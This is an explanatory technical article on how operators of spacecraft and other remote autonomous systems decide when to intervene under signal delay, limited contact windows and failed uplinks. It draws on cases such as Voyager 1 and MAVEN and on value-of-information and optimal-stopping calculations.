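# Decision-making for remote autonomous systems under communication delay and limited contact windows

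## Why can operators not simply step in when something goes wrong?

A remote autonomous system is a machine that works far from the people responsible for it, called operators, and does much of its work without step-by-step direction. Spacecraft are the best-documented examples, but underwater vehicles, drones, driverless cars and software agents share some of the same difficulties. Operators supervise the system over a communication link. They receive telemetry (the system's measurements of its own condition) on the downlink and send commands on the uplink. The link is often slow, open only at certain times, or both. Operators then have to choose between acting on incomplete information and waiting for more, by which time it may be too late to act.

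In a hypothetical case, a small research satellite orbits the Earth and has a single ground station. Four minutes before it drops below the station's horizon, an operator notices that its battery is at 30 °C, two degrees warmer than 100 minutes earlier. The battery suffers damage at 45 °C, and the next contact is ten hours away. If the temperature keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach 42 °C by then and the battery will be unharmed. If it rises a quarter faster, it will reach 45 °C just as contact resumes. Switching off the main instrument would probably cool the battery, but the satellite would certainly miss half a day of observations. It is also possible that the sensor is faulty and the battery is fine, and the operator has only four minutes to find out.

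The satellite is perhaps 2,000 km from the station, and a radio signal covers that in under a hundredth of a second, so distance has very little to do with this problem.

### Where the time goes

"Delay" covers at least five different things here, and a system can suffer badly from one of them and hardly at all from another.

The most obvious cause of delay is the one-way light time, which is how long a radio signal takes to travel between the operators and the system. For Mars this is roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the two planets are, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, so a question and its answer can take most of an hour. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) assumes 20 minutes each way. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission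 Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 minutes for the whole round trip and labels it the worst case, though it holds only when Mars is fairly near. The delay is much longer for Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977 that is now the most distant human-made object. It reached one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion km, on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the response takes another 24.

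The invented satellite has a different problem. It has to wait for a contact window, a period in which operators and the system can exchange signals. For a satellite over a ground station, this is usually called a pass. *Constraint-Aware Execution Planning for Hybrid Space-Ground Compute Workloads* (2026) defines a pass as beginning when the satellite climbs above a minimum angle over the horizon, typically 5 degrees, and ending when it drops below that angle.

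How much contact this gives depends on the orbit and the station's location. Morgan-Jones and Loskot (2019), in *Regional Coverage Analysis of LEO Satellites with Kepler Orbits*, simulated one satellite about 700 km up and one station near the equator. About once a day, the satellite made a cluster of six passes, each about 13 minutes long and some 95 minutes apart, leaving roughly 15 hours without contact between clusters. A station in the far north has more frequent contact with a satellite that flies over the poles. According to *Data flow*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), its ice-measuring satellite CryoSat has contact for about 10 minutes 11 times a day through two stations in northern Sweden. ESA gives the same figures for a single station there, Kiruna. The total is still less than two hours a day. Using several satellites shortens the gaps but may not close them. *LEO Constellation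 Analysis for Satellite IoT* (2026) reports gaps of minutes to hours, as seen from the ground, for the sparse constellations that connect low-cost sensors.

It is easy to forget this wait when asking how much independence a machine needs. De Curtò and colleagues propose an "Autonomy Necessity Score" that depends only on the round-trip signal time τ, in seconds:

$$ANS(\tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{\log_{10}(\tau+1)}{5}\right)$$

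A low-orbit satellite with a signal time (τ) of one second scores 0.06, the paper's Mars missions score 0.585, and a set of buoys on Saturn's moon Titan scores 0.796. In the paper's interpretation, a system at 0.06 can in principle refer every decision to the ground, which is true during a pass. But if the formula uses the 15-hour silence instead of the one-second signal time, the same satellite scores about 0.95, well above Titan. The comparison is slightly unfair because the score is meant to capture the physical limits on a mission, and an agency can always pay for more ground stations, but operators with only one station still face the 15-hour silence.

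Even during a contact window, operators can receive data only at a limited rate. According to ESA, CryoSat receives commands at 2 kilobits per second and sends telemetry at 16, with a separate 100-megabit-per-second link for science data. A ten-minute pass therefore returns about 1.2 megabytes of telemetry, which is ample for current readings but little for the detailed history an engineer would want when investigating an unusual fault. Emptying a full 256-gigabit science recorder would take more than four such passes. De Milliano and co-authors argue that the amount of data a pass can return matters more than the minutes of visibility. A satellite that transmits only while it is high in the sky, and so closer to the station, can use a higher data rate and return more data in a shorter contact.

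Staffing also limits when operators can step in. CryoSat's flight control team used to keep someone at the console ten hours a day, every day. According to the team's slides for the Cryo2ice Symposium (2024), since October 2023 on-call engineers have made only one check a day on non-working days. Text messages alert them to key events, but they may check the satellite properly only once in a day with eleven contacts.

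Diagnosing a fault can take far longer than sending signals to a spacecraft and back. In November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data, although it was still receiving and executing commands, according to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*. A chip in one of its computers had failed. No single free space in memory could hold all the affected code, so the team split it into sections and stored them across the remaining memory, according to Exame's *Voyager 1 chega a um dia-luz da Terra* (2026). Readable engineering data returned after five months, according to NASA information relayed in Pearlman's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024). A round trip took just under two days at the time, so five months allowed more than seventy exchanges. Much of that time was presumably spent finding the fault and writing a repair that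 would not make it worse.

Finally, an operator's action takes time to work. In 2013 a pump in one of the International Space Station's two cooling loops shut down. Parisi and colleagues recount that a flight controller began restarting it immediately, but that half an hour into the incident the loop was still colder than it should have been. The episode lasted 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump. During the Apollo 13 emergency of 1970, controllers believed one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, while the normal procedure for transferring navigation data took about 20. They rewrote the procedure as they went and talked the crew through it step by step, which they could do only because the answers came back within seconds.

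### Seeing the past, commanding the future

If the one-way light time is *d*, operators at time *t* read telemetry that left the system at *t* − *d*, and a command they send immediately arrives at *t* + *d*. By then, the condition they are reacting to is 2*d* old, plus any time they spent thinking and waiting for a contact window.

In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), Voyager's project manager, Suzanne Dodd, explains that a greeting sent at 8 a.m. on Monday brings a reply at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The greeting reaches the spacecraft on Tuesday, and the newest telemetry operators have when they send it left the spacecraft on Sunday morning. With a low-orbit satellite, the signal delay *d* is negligible, so operators see nearly current data during a pass, but their information starts to age when the pass ends.

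This is dangerous because the system may move, burn fuel or change its configuration during the silence. Eurasia Review points out that the first command in the queue can be right when it is sent but wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose the operators of the overheating satellite spend the ten hours preparing a command to turn its battery side away from the Sun. If onboard software has meanwhile switched the instrument off, the battery is already cooling, and the turn could make it too cold.

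For this reason, controllers dislike sending commands "in the blind", without knowing the system's current state. Parisi and colleagues considered how the 2013 cooling fault would have played out on a crewed flight to Mars, with a 20-minute communication delay each way. They concluded that controllers would not risk commanding the faulty valve. The four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms and do most of the immediate work that a large ground team did in 2013.

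The same study describes how operators' role shrinks as the round-trip delay grows. At around 3 seconds, piloting has to move on board. At 5 to 10 seconds, controllers can no longer reliably catch a crew member's slip before it does damage. At around 10 minutes, the crew must handle the entire immediate response. The thresholds beyond 3 seconds are educated guesses, since no crewed mission has flown with such delays, but landing on Mars is a clear uncrewed example. The descent takes about seven minutes, as de Curtò and colleagues note, which is less than a single round trip. The lander would be on the ground, intact or not, before a reply to its first signal could reach it.

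### Delay, outage and loss of contact

Operators can plan around a steady delay because every signal still arrives. During an outage, nothing gets through, and the consequences depend heavily on whether operators knew it was coming.

Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972, had a predictable communications outage on 6 April 2026. Its Orion spacecraft passed behind the Moon, which blocked the radio path to the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* had listed the blackout in advance as 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time. The spacecraft went silent at 6:44, and the log records the signal returning at about 7:24. At 7:00, while nobody on Earth could reach it, the spacecraft made its closest approach to the Moon, some 6,500 km above the surface. The outage was uneventful because mission control knew when it would start, what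 would cause it and when it should end. Silence would have been cause for concern only if it had continued well past the expected end, for example until 7:40. Four days later, hot plasma around the returning capsule cut communications again, also as expected.

About 51 minutes after the same mission launched on 1 April, communications unexpectedly dropped out for a short time. Starlust's *Artemis II* reports that this had no effect on the crew or the mission.

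An unexpected loss of contact is harder to diagnose, because operators hear nothing whether the spacecraft has failed or its antenna is pointing the wrong way. Voyager 1 did not respond to the Deep Space Network on 18 and 19 October 2026, and its signal reappeared on the 20th. Howell (2026), in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*, reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had turned on, and that the cause was still under investigation.

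Contact can also fail partially, so that a signal arrives without data. On 14 November 2026, the Voyager team learned that an antenna in Australia was receiving the probe's carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries data, but no data. Engineers can infer from the carrier alone that the probe's antenna still points at Earth and that its transmitter works, as IBTimes UK explains, but they can infer very little else. NASA was still working on the problem on 25 November, according to Exame.

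### What operators can do

Back at the ground station, with the battery at 30 °C, the operator has four options.

Operators can intervene by sending a command that changes what the system would otherwise do, but even a modest command can backfire. On 16 October 2024, engineers sent Voyager 1 a command to turn on a heater. The probe should have had ample power for it, but the command triggered its fault protection. The engineers learned of the problem two days later, when they looked for the probe's response and could not detect its signal, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA*.

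The team next chose to gather more information. The main transmitter, which uses a frequency range called X-band, had turned off. NASA says the team did not want to risk turning it back on before knowing what had triggered the fault protection, so on 22 October it sent a command to confirm that a second, S-band transmitter was working. This check took another round trip of nearly two days. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on the value of information, meaning how much one more observation is likely to improve the decision.

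Operators can also wait for a system to recover without their help, as Voyager 1 did in October 2026 before engineers could send a fix. This is weak evidence that waiting is a good policy, because the distance left the engineers little choice and NASA is investigating whether the episode is connected to the loss of data in November.

The recovery was partly due to the fourth option, which is to rely on what the system already has instructions to do alone. Voyager's computers are programmed to swap thrusters when they detect a fault in the active set. Engineers use the term "delegated authority" for decisions that operators let the system make by itself, within limits they set beforehand. For spacecraft, the most familiar example is safe mode, a simple state that maintains power, temperature and communication until operators can intervene.

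The operator could combine these options by using the remaining four minutes to load a command that switches the instrument off only if the battery passes 40 °C. If the sensor works properly, this protects the battery and keeps the observations if the warming stops. A faulty sensor could cause a false alarm, which is an unnecessary intervention. It could also fail to register a real rise in temperature and cause a missed detection, which is a failure to intervene when the battery needs it.

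The last command opportunity is the latest contact window in which a command could still take effect in time. If the operator sends nothing during the pass now ending and the battery reaches 45 °C in the ninth hour, this pass was that opportunity. The operator would not have recognized it at the time, because the battery was at 30 °C and the trend pointed to 42 °C.

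## How do contact schedules set the real deadline for a decision?

The operator with the overheating battery has one pass left, so the deadline is the end of that pass. Usually several passes remain, and operators have to find the deadline by working backwards from the event they want to prevent.

### Counting back from the event

Suppose a low-orbit satellite will be in trouble at 20:00 unless somebody intervenes. The remedy, perhaps a slow change of orbit, needs 3 hours to take effect, so the command has to arrive by 17:00. The satellite has passes at 08:10, 09:50 and 19:30. The 19:30 pass is too late, so the last chance to send the command is at 09:50. Engineers also need 4 hours to write the commands, test them and get them approved. The decision is therefore due by 05:50, more than 14 hours before the event.

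In general, let *E* be the time of the event, *A* the time the action needs to take effect, *d* the one-way light time (negligible in this example) and *P* the preparation time. If the passes start at times *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the last useful pass *w* and the decision deadline *D* are

$$w = \max\{w_i : w_i + d + A \le E\}, \qquad D = w - P$$

Counting from the start of the pass is slightly cautious, since a pass lasts several minutes, but it leaves time to resend a command that does not get through.

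A measurement made at noon is too late to affect this decision. Telemetry from both morning passes also arrives too late, because the passes come after the 05:50 deadline. The operators have to decide using what they received the day before.

If the operators can borrow another ground station with a pass at 16:40, the deadline moves to 12:40. The noon measurement then becomes useful if it comes from something on the ground, such as a tracking radar, and if somebody can analyse it in 40 minutes. If the satellite makes the measurement, the result stays on board until 16:40, four hours after the deadline. The operators mainly gain the chance to read the telemetry from 08:10 and 09:50 before they decide. The value of a later measurement has to be calculated separately, but extra command paths can matter a great deal when a collision warning comes late.

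Small changes to the example have uneven effects:

| Change to the example | Last useful pass | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| None | 09:50 | 05:50 |
| Extra pass at 16:40 | 16:40 | 12:40 |
| Extra pass at 16:40, but the event comes at 19:30 | 09:50 | 05:50 |
| Preparation takes 1 hour instead of 4 | 09:50 | 08:50 |
| Action takes effect in 20 minutes instead of 3 hours | 19:30 | 15:30 |

The deadline jumps from one pass to another. With the extra pass, the operators have only 20 minutes to spare, so an event that comes half an hour early shortens their decision time by almost seven hours. If they revised the predicted time during the morning, the new deadline would already have gone by. A one-way light time of 20 minutes, the figure Parisi and colleagues assume for Mars, would also use up the whole margin.

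Cutting preparation to one hour moves the deadline to after the 08:10 pass, so the operators get fresh telemetry without paying for another antenna.

The pass times in a schedule are somewhat optimistic. Cesari, Pergoli and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Spacecraft Memory Dump Optimization*, describe how engineers plan downlinks from Earth-observation satellites. A mountain, a tree or another antenna may still block the signal after a satellite has risen above the horizon. The engineers wait until the satellite has reached 5 degrees above the horizon and cleared the obstacles, then add a safety margin before it starts sending stored data. If the ground antenna still locks on too late, some data are lost, and an engineer has to request them again by hand at the next pass.

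Such satellites also have a slower routine schedule. According to Cesari and colleagues, a planning engineer sets all their activities once a week and uploads the commands during passes. They propose letting onboard software adjust the safety margins based on earlier passes, so that corrections don't have to wait for the next pass. Using data from the ocean-monitoring satellite Sentinel-6, they report an improvement of more than 60% over traditional techniques. The task is narrow, and a wrong margin leads to some lost data and a delay.

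### Getting time on an antenna

Operators of a low-orbit satellite can often rent time at another station. A deep-space mission has fewer choices because picking up a faint signal from hundreds of millions of kilometres away takes a very large dish. NASA's Deep Space Network has such dishes at three sites, in California, Spain and Australia. The sites are far enough apart that a distant spacecraft is nearly always in view of at least one as the Earth turns.

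A mission gets a contact window only if its spacecraft is in view of an antenna and the mission has time reserved on it. Dozens of missions share the antennas, and their teams request time months in advance. Software helps find clashes, and the teams negotiate over those that remain. A team that gives up a pass may move the deadline for a decision it does not yet know it will have to make.

The Deep Space Network has little antenna time to spare. NASA's inspector general reported in 2023 that demand had at times exceeded supply by as much as 40%. Crewed flights to the Moon add to the load and take precedence over most science missions. Antenna failures make the shortage worse. In September 2025 the 70-metre dish at Goldstone, California, turned too far, straining its cables and pipes and causing a flood. Each site has only one dish of that size, and matching it requires combining several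 smaller antennas that other missions also need.

If a spacecraft is in danger, its team can declare a spacecraft emergency. The network then gives it priority, even over time already scheduled for other missions. This is one way to get the 16:40 pass in the example above. If another mission's team was counting on that pass, its last opportunity to send commands moves earlier, to the morning, and its own decision may already be overdue.

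The team also has to notice an emergency before declaring one. The declaration can then shorten the wait for the next pass, but it cannot make up for the hours already lost while nobody was listening.

### The daily cycle on Mars

Planning for Mars rovers is a daily routine with its own deadline. Curiosity and Perseverance, NASA's two working rovers, send most of their data through orbiters. After a day of driving, a rover typically sends its position and pictures through an afternoon relay pass. The team on Earth uses this data to plan the next day and sends the commands in the Martian morning.

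A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so this cycle moves later each day by the clock in California, where the teams are based. In an example with invented but realistic times, the results arrive at 23:00 and the next commands have to leave at 17:00 the following day. A planning shift from 08:00 to 16:00 fits in between. Three weeks later, the results arrive at 13:00 and the commands have to leave at 07:00 the next morning. The gap is still 18 hours, but the next shift starts an hour after the commands are due, so the team has to finish the plan in the three hours left of the current shift.

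Rover teams call days affected in this way "restricted". They usually write a plan covering two Martian days and leave out anything that depends on seeing the first day's results. For example, if the rover drives on the first day, it will not extend its arm on the second, because the team has not yet seen what is in front of it. The rover still does other work, such as taking pictures or measuring the weather.

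The alternative is to staff the control room on Martian time. Teams do this for the first few months after a landing, when each day is especially valuable, but shifts that start 40 minutes later every day are exhausting. So *P* in the formula includes both the work and the time spent waiting for the people who do it.

### When the Sun is in the way

About every two years, Mars and Earth are on opposite sides of the Sun, an alignment called solar conjunction. Charged particles from the Sun can then corrupt radio signals. Operators usually suspend communications because a partial or distorted command could make a spacecraft do something dangerous (Kuthunur, 2026, *After a month of no answer*, Space.com).

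In the most recent conjunction, NASA had no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026. The Curiosity team gave slightly wider dates, 27 December to 20 January, in a blog post carried by Mars Daily (2025). A team that wanted to change what its spacecraft would do on 15 January had to send the commands more than two weeks earlier, so it had to decide around Christmas.

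The dates of a solar conjunction are known years ahead, so teams can prepare. Curiosity's team spent late December finishing its last activities before the break. The MAVEN orbiter's team was in a much worse position, because it was looking for a spacecraft that had disappeared three weeks earlier.

MAVEN had been studying the upper atmosphere of Mars since 2014. On 6 December 2025 it passed behind the planet as seen from Earth, a routine 20-to-30-minute loss of contact. Its telemetry had been normal beforehand, and project manager Mike Moreau said there had been no sign of a problem in the previous week, according to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026). The Deep Space Network listened for MAVEN when it should have reappeared but detected no signal.

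The team had 23 days before solar conjunction interrupted communication. It sent commands to restart the orbiter's flight computer without being able to confirm that they had arrived. NASA reported that Curiosity pointed a camera at the part of the sky where the orbiter should have been on 16 and 20 December and found nothing. NASA stopped the search during the conjunction and resumed it in January with the Deep Space Network and the Green Bank Observatory's 100-metre radio telescope in West Virginia.

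Later findings suggest that the solar conjunction made little difference to the outcome for MAVEN. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, writes that the loss came at one of the worst possible times, which was a reasonable view in January.

The evidence comes from fragments of telemetry that engineers found in radio recordings the network had made for a science experiment. They showed that MAVEN was in safe mode when it emerged and was rotating at 2.7 revolutions per minute. It normally keeps its solar panels pointed at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth. At that rate of rotation, the panels could not have produced enough power, and normal communication was probably impossible. SpaceNews' *NASA declares end to MAVEN Mars mission* reports that the batteries drained over several hours. If that is right, the spacecraft was beyond help about three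 weeks before the conjunction began.

The real deadline was probably on 6 December itself, and the team could not have known it. The spacecraft's batteries had lasted a few hours, and NASA first described the unexpected rotation publicly on 15 December, nine days into the search, Kuthunur recounts. Even an immediate diagnosis might not have helped, because Mars was near its greatest distance from the Earth, a signal took around 20 minutes each way, and it is doubtful that a spinning spacecraft could have received a useful command.

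The last command opportunity may also have come before MAVEN went behind Mars, when all its systems looked normal. This depends on what caused the rotation, and no cause has been published. NASA declared the mission over on 3 June 2026, after a review board concluded that the spacecraft was unrecoverable, and will not try to contact it again. SpaceNews reported then that the board's final report was a couple of months away. As of 28 October, the cause was still not public and the report was due by the end of the year, according to Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026). Weitering (2026), in *On this day in space! Nov. 18, 2013*, gives no newer explanation.

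MAVEN's loss changed the schedule for the rovers too, because the orbiter relayed their data. It had carried out 8% of the relay sessions at Mars but returned 18% of the data, SpaceNews reports. An average MAVEN session therefore carried about two and a half times as much data as an average session through the other orbiters, so replacing each MAVEN pass with one pass by another orbiter would typically return less data. NASA scheduled additional passes by the remaining orbiters and changed the rovers' daily plans.

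Officials say the effect has been modest. Tiffany Morgan, who directs NASA's Mars Exploration Program, told reporters that science data now sometimes arrive slightly later because fewer orbiters are in view, and that MAVEN had mattered more for science data than for operational data. Planning teams presumably need operational data most urgently, which would explain why rover operations have continued. But the network now has less backup. One of NASA's two remaining orbiters has been working for about 25 years, and the relay satellite that NASA ordered in September 2026 is not due until the end of 2028, according to Exame.

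### Planning for an uplink that fails

So far, the worked example has assumed that a command sent at 09:50 will arrive. If it does not, the next pass is at 19:30, which is too late to keep the satellite out of trouble. Operators who want a second chance have to aim for 08:10 and keep 09:50 in reserve, which brings the decision forward to 04:10. With the extra pass at 16:40, they can aim for 09:50 and keep 16:40 in reserve, but the decision is then due at 05:50 again. Operators can use the extra pass either to decide later or to have a second attempt, but not both.

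If one uplink in 20 fails, a second attempt reduces the chance of missing the deadline from 5% to 0.25%, provided the failures are unrelated. They may well be related, since a broken ground station transmitter would spoil both passes.

The German Space Operations Center builds this kind of reserve into its normal work with TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two radar satellites that fly in close formation. Göttfert, Lenzen and colleagues explain in *Robust Commanding* that the planners group two neighbouring passes into one "uplink session". New instructions apply only after the second pass, so a failure in the first does no harm. Each upload also contains enough instructions to last until the session after next, so the satellites still have an older plan to follow if a whole session fails.

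This approach reduces flexibility. The planners cannot change anything due to happen between the two passes, even if the first upload succeeds. If an upload fails, they may not have time to calculate a new plan before the next pass. In the worked example, the morning passes are 100 minutes apart and preparation takes four hours, so a plan that has to be rewritten after a failure at 08:10 will not be ready at 09:50.

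Göttfert and colleagues propose planning for failed uplinks in advance. Their planning software prepares a set of commands for each possible outcome of every uplink. When a pass fails, the ground system picks the set that matches what is actually on board and sends it at the next opportunity, so nobody has to calculate a new plan in a hurry.

The method requires the spacecraft to accept or reject each set of commands as a whole, so that an interrupted upload never leaves part of a plan on board. It also requires software, written specifically for each mission, that can repair a plan after a failed upload.

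Every command set must leave the spacecraft safe if no other set ever arrives. Suppose an instrument should run through the next two planning periods. The first period's set ends with a command to switch the instrument off, and the second period's set begins by deleting that command. The instrument keeps running if both sets arrive, but switches off and waits if the second is lost. The sets must arrive in order, because if the second arrives first, there is no command for it to delete, and the switch-off command in the first set will still take effect.

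In a simple use of the method, operators change what a satellite does during the same pass in which they send the change. They prepare three files: a short set of immediate commands, a plan for after the pass that assumes the commands arrived, and a plan that assumes they did not. They send the commands first, then the plan that assumes they arrived. If the antenna locks on late and there is no time for the commands, they send the other plan, and the satellite carries on as before.

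The number of files grows quickly. For three passes shared between two satellites, the authors count seven sets: one for the opening pass, two for the next and four for the last. This assumes that the operators learn whether each upload worked before the next pass starts. When passes overlap, as they do for the two radar satellites, a team may send a set on the assumption that an earlier upload succeeded and find out later that it failed. The preparation then has to cover what the team believed at each pass as well as what happened. For the *n*th pass in a session, the number of possible histories is

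$$2^{n(n-1)/2}$$

which gives 1, 2, 8 and 64 for the first four passes, or 75 sets altogether. If the team can trust that a reported failure will never turn out to be a success, the 64 histories for the fourth pass fall to 24. A mission can also decide to ignore unlikely combinations, or simply stop sending commands after a failure and plan again.

The method guarantees less for a pair of satellites in formation than for a single satellite. Each satellite's plan stays free of conflicts, but if only one satellite receives its update, an observation that needs both may fail. The paper describes a design and reports no flight results. It names EnMAP, a German Earth-observation satellite, as the planned first user.

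The same preparation could help when the operators have not yet decided. In the worked example, they could write and approve the commands for the remedy overnight, read the 08:10 telemetry, and decide just before the 09:50 pass whether to send them. This moves the decision from 05:50 to 09:50, but the four hours of preparation still have to start by 05:50. If the 08:10 telemetry points to a remedy that nobody has prepared, it is too late to write the commands for that pass.

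## When is it better to wait for the next window than to act now?

Operators can use a contact schedule to work out how long they can put off a decision, but not whether they should. Suppose a satellite is in contact now and has one more pass before it is too late to send a command. Its telemetry shows possible signs of a sticking valve. Such readings are usually harmless, and the engineers put the chance of a real fault at one in five. A real fault will cause a loss of 100 if nobody treats it. The remedy always works but causes a loss of 10, mostly in missed observations. Both losses are in the same unit, which could be days of science or hundreds of thousands of euros.

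The operators can send the remedy now, or they can read the telemetry from the next pass and then decide.

### The cost of each choice

To find the expected loss of a choice, operators multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results. Ignoring the valve altogether has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Sending the remedy has a loss of 10 whether or not the fault is real, so sending it is the better choice if the operators must decide now. With these losses, sending the remedy is better than ignoring the valve whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%, which is the loss from sending the remedy divided by the loss it prevents.

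Operators have to average the losses from the possible outcomes rather than calculate the loss from the average measurement. Suppose the battery in the earlier example, which is damaged at 45 °C, is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 48 °C. The average of 42 °C is harmless, but the battery has a 50% chance of damage. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about pollution, which may do little harm up to some threshold and severe harm beyond it.

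Now suppose the operators wait for the next downlink and send the remedy only if it shows a fault. It will show one 90% of the time if there is a fault and 10% of the time if there isn't. For now, assume the satellite is certain to survive until the downlink.

| What happens | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is real and the downlink detects it | 0.18 | 10 | 1.8 |
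| The fault is real and the downlink misses it | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| There is no fault, but the downlink raises a false alarm | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| There is no fault and the reading is clear | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected loss of 4.6, less than half the loss from acting now. Most of the time nothing is wrong, so operators who wait usually avoid a remedy they don't need.

The difference of 5.4 is the value of the next reading. Ronald Howard, an American engineer and decision analyst, worked out in 1966 how to value information this way, by comparing the best expected result without it to the best expected result with it. A perfect test would cut the expected loss from 10 to 2, which is the expected loss from treating only the real faults. The test would therefore be worth 8, and no information about this valve can be worth more than that.

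Waiting is less attractive if the fault may strike first. Let *h* be the probability that a real fault destroys the satellite before the next window. This adds 0.2 × *h* × 100, or 20*h*, to the expected loss. The 3.8 that came from real faults in the table now applies only if the satellite survives, so it shrinks to 3.8(1 − *h*). The 0.8 for false alarms stays the same:

$$20h + 3.8(1-h) + 0.8 = 4.6 + 16.2h$$

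This reaches 10 when *h* is one third. Below that, waiting is better. Above it, the operators should act now.

The contact schedule affects the calculation through *h*, the chance that a real fault destroys the satellite before the next pass. If that chance is 5% in any given hour, *h* reaches one third when the next pass is just under eight hours away. At that rate, for the satellite that Morgan-Jones and Loskot simulated, *h* is about 0.08 and the expected loss from waiting is 5.9 when the next pass is 95 minutes away. At the start of the satellite's 15-hour silence, *h* is about 0.54 and the expected loss is 13.3. Operators could therefore see identical telemetry at two passes on the same day and be right to wait at one and intervene at the other.

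All this assumes that the next pass goes ahead. If it fails altogether, the operators get no reading and cannot send the remedy, so the expected loss is the full 20. Let *q* be the probability of such a failure and set *h* at 0.1, which makes waiting cost 6.22 when the pass works. The expected loss is now

$$(1-q) \times 6.22 + q \times 20$$

which passes 10 when *q* is about 27%. Ground stations are normally far more reliable than that, but a suspected fault in the satellite's own radio or pointing could easily make a failed pass that likely. If the downlink might fail but the uplink will work, the operators can still send the remedy in the blind at the next pass. They can then tolerate a failure chance of about two thirds before acting now becomes better.

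### More than one pass to come

Suppose there are two more passes instead of one, and a real fault has a 10% chance of destroying the satellite before each pass. The operators can intervene now, after the first reading or after the second. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem because the operators have to choose when to stop waiting. They solve it by working backwards from the last command opportunity, when waiting is no longer an option.

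At the last pass, the operators should intervene if the chance of a real fault is above 10%, as before. One pass earlier, they can calculate the expected loss from waiting because they already know how they would respond to each possible reading at the last pass. If the chance of a real fault is *p*, that loss is 1 + 26.1*p* over the range that matters here, and acting now is better when *p* is above about 34%. For the pass before that, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 43%. Operators should therefore require stronger evidence to intervene when more passes remain.

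With *p* at 20%, they should wait for the first reading. If it shows a fault, the chance of a real fault rises to 67% and they should intervene immediately, because waiting for the second reading would raise the expected loss from 10 to about 16. If the first reading is clear, the chance falls to 2.4%. Checking the valve again at the last pass then has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for ignoring it. This plan has an overall expected loss of 5.6, compared with 6.2 if only one pass remained, so the second reading helps much less than the first.

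Waiting for a second reading may not help. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two readings are unrelated, but a sensor with a constant bias will probably make the same mistake twice. Operators gain more from a reading by a different sensor than from a second reading by the same one. The example also assumes that each reading is current, which would not be true on a deep-space mission.

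In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) studied how long a decision-maker should keep measuring. In their model, a controller starts between two rewards at opposite ends of a line. It is given the value of one reward but must estimate the other from noisy measurements that arrive at set times. The model penalizes both delay and movement. The controller can commit to a reward early or stay uncommitted until the next measurement.

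In the analysis, which works backwards from the last measurement, delay is most often worthwhile when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small. This held under two quite different sets of rules for how the controller moves. The valve example is similar. An engineer who is nearly sure either way gains little from another reading, and a high *h* makes the penalty for waiting large.

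They also derived a limit on the number of useful measurements. If each measurement has a typical error of σ and the controller has already made *j* of them, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}}$$

In the paper's example σ is 0.5, so a second measurement is worth at most 0.14 and a ninth at most 0.024. Waiting for each one carries a penalty of 0.05. Reaching a reward can carry a penalty of up to 0.025, and the proof allows for a controller that avoids this penalty entirely by continuing to wait. The net penalty for waiting is then just under 0.025, which is slightly more than the ninth measurement can be worth, so the controller can ignore every measurement after the eighth.

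Eight is an upper limit, and the controller may do better to commit much sooner. The proof holds only if waiting for one measurement carries a larger penalty than reaching a reward, and the measurements are equally accurate and evenly spaced. Contact windows often come in clusters rather than at even intervals, so operators would have to do the full backward calculation. Wald's sequential test, which researchers have applied to satellite collision warnings, also stops collecting evidence once the evidence passes a threshold.

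Most missions have more choices than "act" and "wait". Planners can handle these with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions in which the present state and the action taken determine the probability of each possible next state. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) presents an MDP for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity. Air resistance lowers their orbit, and each month the operators can burn some of their limited fuel to raise it. How much height they lose depends on the Sun's activity, which nobody can predict well years ahead.

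The software starts at the end of the mission and works back month by month, calculating the best action for every combination of altitude, fuel and time since the last burn. Planners can run it again when they know more about the Sun or the remaining fuel. One long burn would keep the satellites up for as long as possible but, according to the paper, would leave no fuel if the plan had to change.

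### When waiting has no value

According to Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, future information is worthless if it either adds nothing to what the decision-maker already knows or cannot affect any later decision.

The second condition holds whenever new information arrives after the last command opportunity, as the telemetry from the 19:30 pass did in the earlier scheduling example.

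Information that arrives in time can also be useless if the operators would do the same thing whatever it showed. In the valve example with *h* at zero, an alarm at the next pass raises a 1% initial probability of a real fault to about 8%, which is still too low to justify the remedy. A clear reading lowers a 60% initial probability to about 14%, which is still high enough to justify it. The next reading can change the engineers' decision only if the initial probability is between about 1.2% and 50%. Above 50%, they may as well intervene now, and if waiting carries any risk, intervening now is better.

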